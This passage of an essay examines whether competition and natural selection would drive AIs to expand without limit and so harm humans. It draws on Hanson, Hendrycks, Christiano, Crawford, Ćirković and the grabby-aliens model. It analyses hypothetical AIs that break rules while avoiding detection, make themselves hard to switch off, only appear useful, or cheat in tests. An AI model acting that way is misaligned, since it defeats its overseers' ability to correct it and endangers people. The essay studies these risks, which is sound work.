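The economist Robin Hanson writes in *The Great Filter* that colonists who "travel too slow, linger too long, or choose not to replicate" become outnumbered. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models this process. In the model, colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars, which belong to whoever arrives first. If the colonies at the front have resources to spare, some will use them to travel faster and pull ahead. This continues until nobody can go faster without dying out. Each colony then launches a great many seeds, of which on average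 one survives to found another colony.

The colonists at the front therefore spend what they have on speed and on seeds tough enough to survive the trip, whatever their ancestors wanted. Hanson says this result assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies are free to act on those values, that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, and that the process has gone on for a long time.

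Hanson's 2009 essay *This Is the Dream Time*, which he revisits in *dreamtime drift*, applies similar reasoning to wealth. He thinks people today are unusual because they are rich enough to survive even when they act on false beliefs or on values that do not help them multiply. People in rich countries have few children, but groups such as the Hutterites, a communal Christian sect, grow much faster. Hanson expects our distant descendants to live closer to subsistence and to behave in ways that help them survive and spread.

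This is a serious problem for the hopeful answer, which assumes that AIs would have plenty of resources. A civilisation of AIs could own a galaxy and still be poor if its members multiplied until each had barely enough to run. Sparing others would then require a greater sacrifice from each of them than from the single rich AI in the price-of-decency model.

### Competition between developers

A similar process could begin long before any AI leaves Earth. A company would probably replace an AI that did a modest amount of work and then lost interest, as Yudkowsky predicts for the AI that retires to the woods.

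In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the researcher Dan Hendrycks gives a general reason to expect expanding AIs to displace restrained ones. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AIs can meet all three conditions without genes. Companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whichever sell best. Web browsers developed this way. Microsoft used its power to keep people on Internet Explorer, but they left for better browsers anyway, and Internet Explorer's replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

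Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AIs. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to make more money. An AI embedded in a company's daily operations is also more likely to survive than one the company can easily switch off.

But developers select for what they can sell, which need not include a desire for resources. A company wants an AI that works as hard on its thousandth task as on its first, and such an AI could want nothing for itself. Customers also have reason to avoid AIs that misbehave in some ways, such as by deleting a colleague's files. In Gray Swan's tests, the agents that cheated least came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most successful developers. Competition is therefore a strong reason to expect hard-working AIs, but a weaker reason to expect insatiable ones. The danger is greater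 where customers can't tell a useful AI from one that only appears useful, since, as Hendrycks notes, the second kind can spread too.

### Stopping the competition

A single AI that controlled everything within reach could stop growing without being overtaken. Hendrycks describes a hopeful story in which a trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that few others bother to develop their own. He considers this very unlikely, because he expects many different AIs to improve gradually. Even if one AI did become dominant and no longer faced pressure from competitors to expand, it could still expand because its goals favored growth.

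Several AIs might instead agree to limit themselves. Hanson (2008) argues that our descendants could use up their environment as fast as they can or disturb it as little as possible, depending on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. An agreement would probably have to come early. In an email discussion of his model, Hanson (1998) explained that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. If each light-year of lead doubled the resources needed, a lead of 20 light-years would multiply them by about a million.

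Wei Dai replied that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. An agreement not to expand might therefore need enforcers spread almost as widely as the expanders would have been. They could leave most planets alone, but they would have to stay loyal over enormous distances, which is a problem for any AI that does not trust its own agents.

Wei Dai also suggested that regions might compete only at their borders, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

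There may also be too few generations for selection to have much effect. Hanson's colonists make relatively short trips, whereas *Space races* discusses a plan for long-range settlement with few generations and limited resources. Suppose one type of colonist gains 1 percent on another in each generation. If each trip is 100 light-years, crossing the Milky Way takes 1,000 generations, and the ratio of the better type to the other grows about 21,000-fold. If the first AI instead sends probes directly to distant galaxies and they settle everything in two generations, the better type gains only 2 percent. The values of whoever launched the probes would then matter much more than selection along the way.

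### Whether competition removes kindness

Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that selection favours patience more than selfishness. An altruist who wants to fill space with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist can expand just as fast and help others later. In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) reconstructs the argument as the claim that people who care most about the distant future will have the most influence over it, and that their values will on the whole be fairly good.

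If Christiano is right, stopping handicaps an AI far more than a little kindness does. The table compares AIs that start out equal and could each grow by 1 percent a year.

| Part of each year's growth the AI gives up | Time until it has half as much as an AI that gives up nothing |
|---|---|
| All of it | 70 years |
| A tenth | 700 years |
| A hundredth | 7,000 years |
| A millionth | 70 million years |

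Growth at this rate would end long before 70 million years, so an AI that gave up a millionth of its growth would hardly fall behind. But an AI that accepted a moral limit on how much it could take would eventually be in the first row, even if its reasons were good.

Hendrycks's example of lions shows when selection removes kindness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers then become ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long, since lions that carried it would have fewer cubs of their own. For an AI that owned the Sun's output, leaving Earth its sunlight would be a far smaller handicap than sparing cubs is for a lion.

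The handicap could be much larger at the beginning. If two young AIs were racing to build the first probes, one that refused to strip the Earth could lose. Competition therefore threatens slight kindness most before the AIs leave Earth, when humans are also easiest to harm.

Crawford objects that people with terrible values can be patient too. In one of his models, 1 percent of a population are patient people with good values, 0.2 percent are fanatics, and the rest care mainly about the short term. The three groups spread at rates of 1.5, 1.8 and 1, respectively. The first group's share rises to just over 20 percent, then falls as the fanatics overtake it. Crawford chose these rates for illustration and thinks it rather implausible that fanatics would always spread faster, though they might be more willing to seize power and break rules. He concludes that nobody should be confident about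 which group will win. Christiano's argument shows only that kindness can survive competition, not that the competitors will be kind to begin with.

Lincoln Cannon doubts that superintelligences without benevolence could last. He thinks evolutionary pressures have pushed humans towards greater benevolence, and questions whether a mind too inflexible to respond to the same pressures would be superintelligent. He also asks whether an AI could succeed at making money or winning at chess if it destroyed the setting that made those goals possible. Even so, he agrees that designers should work carefully to build in benevolence rather than assume it will appear.

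Vallstrom gives a more specific reason to expect cooperation. Suppose two foragers each find more food than they can use, while their neighbours find nothing. If only one of them shares, only that one will have a living neighbour to help in return when their luck turns. Extra food is worth little to someone who already has plenty, so the forager who shares gives up little and gains a future helper.

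This could well make AIs cooperate with one another. But it would protect humans only if humans could reciprocate, and it would not stop a cooperative group of AIs from spreading into empty space. Cannon's argument has a similar gap, because an AI that had already destroyed its rivals could expand without the risk of losing a war.

### The evidence of the empty sky

If expanders usually win, we might expect to see the results of older competitions elsewhere. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) cites an estimate that the typical Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about a million years, so even with long stops on the way, an early civilisation would have had time to settle all of it. Yet astronomers have found no sign of large-scale engineering in the Milky Way or other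 galaxies, a puzzle often called the Fermi paradox.

One explanation is that expanding civilisations exist but are rare and distant. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call them "grabby" if they spread, visibly change the space they control and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. They argue from how early humans seem to have appeared. If advanced life must pass through six very unlikely steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce it. Many small stars will outlast the Sun by far, so most civilisations should arise in the distant future. Our early appearance makes more sense if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers.

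According to *Grabby Aliens*, such civilisations appear about once per million galaxies and expand at more than half the speed of light. This speed helps explain why we don't see them. If one started a billion light-years away and expanded at 90 percent of the speed of light, its ships would reach us only about 110 million years after the first light from its expansion, ignoring the expansion of the universe. The aliens' expansion would be visible from here only during that period, after which we would be inside their territory.

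These estimates depend on how many unlikely steps there were, which researchers infer from Earth's history alone. Hanson and colleagues also assume that grabby civilisations exist and that humanity's date is typical of when they begin. So the model shows how expansion could be compatible with an empty sky, but it isn't independent evidence that AIs would expand.

Ćirković favours the other explanation, that advanced civilisations choose to stay small. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps colonising, with a "city-state", which uses the resources near its home star as efficiently as possible. He thinks the urge to fill every available space comes from biological evolution and would fade in beings that no longer reproduce biologically. Spreading out also slows communication and computing, and conquering inhabited systems could use more resources than it gained. A city-state would not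 soon run out of energy. Fusion in stars releases less than 1 percent of their mass as usable energy, and Ćirković says the gravity of a dead star offers at least ten times more. An efficient civilisation would waste so little light that we would probably not notice it.

These are plausible reasons for many civilisations to stay at home. Vallstrom adds that most of them may get too little benefit from extra resources to bother colonising a galaxy. But these reasons can explain an empty sky only if almost all civilisations stay at home, because a single expander could fill a galaxy. If each of 1,000 civilisations had an independent 1 percent chance of expanding, the chance that none expanded would be about 1 in 23,000.

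Each civilisation would also have to restrain all its members for as long as it lasted. If the chance that some group broke away and started expanding was one in a million each year, the chance of it happening within a million years would still be about 63 percent. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes in his 1998 paper, believed that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves. They recognised that this theory required peaceful habits to apply "with very high precision" to every state and individual in the surviving civilisations.

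Hanson and colleagues calculate that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilisations can turn grabby if even one other quiet civilisation is ever to have existed in our galaxy. The limit falls to about 1 in 10 million if one is to be active there now, assuming that each lasts a million years.

Ćirković doubts explanations based on catastrophes or stagnation because they might not apply to every civilisation in a galaxy with so many habitable places. The same objection applies to his own theory. His best answer is that city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. Most civilisations would then need to hold back, but a few exceptions would not undermine the theory. This is another version of the enforced agreement, and it would also need guards across the galaxy. Ćirković also accepts that the astronomical evidence is not conclusive by itself.

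Rarity seems the better explanation for the lack of visible civilisations, because it does not require thousands of independent civilisations to make the same choice. If civilisations are rare, we can learn very little from the empty sky about what superintelligences want, since there may be none close enough to observe. Even if Ćirković is right that advanced civilisations stay small, we could not tell from here whether their AIs had spared the beings who made them.
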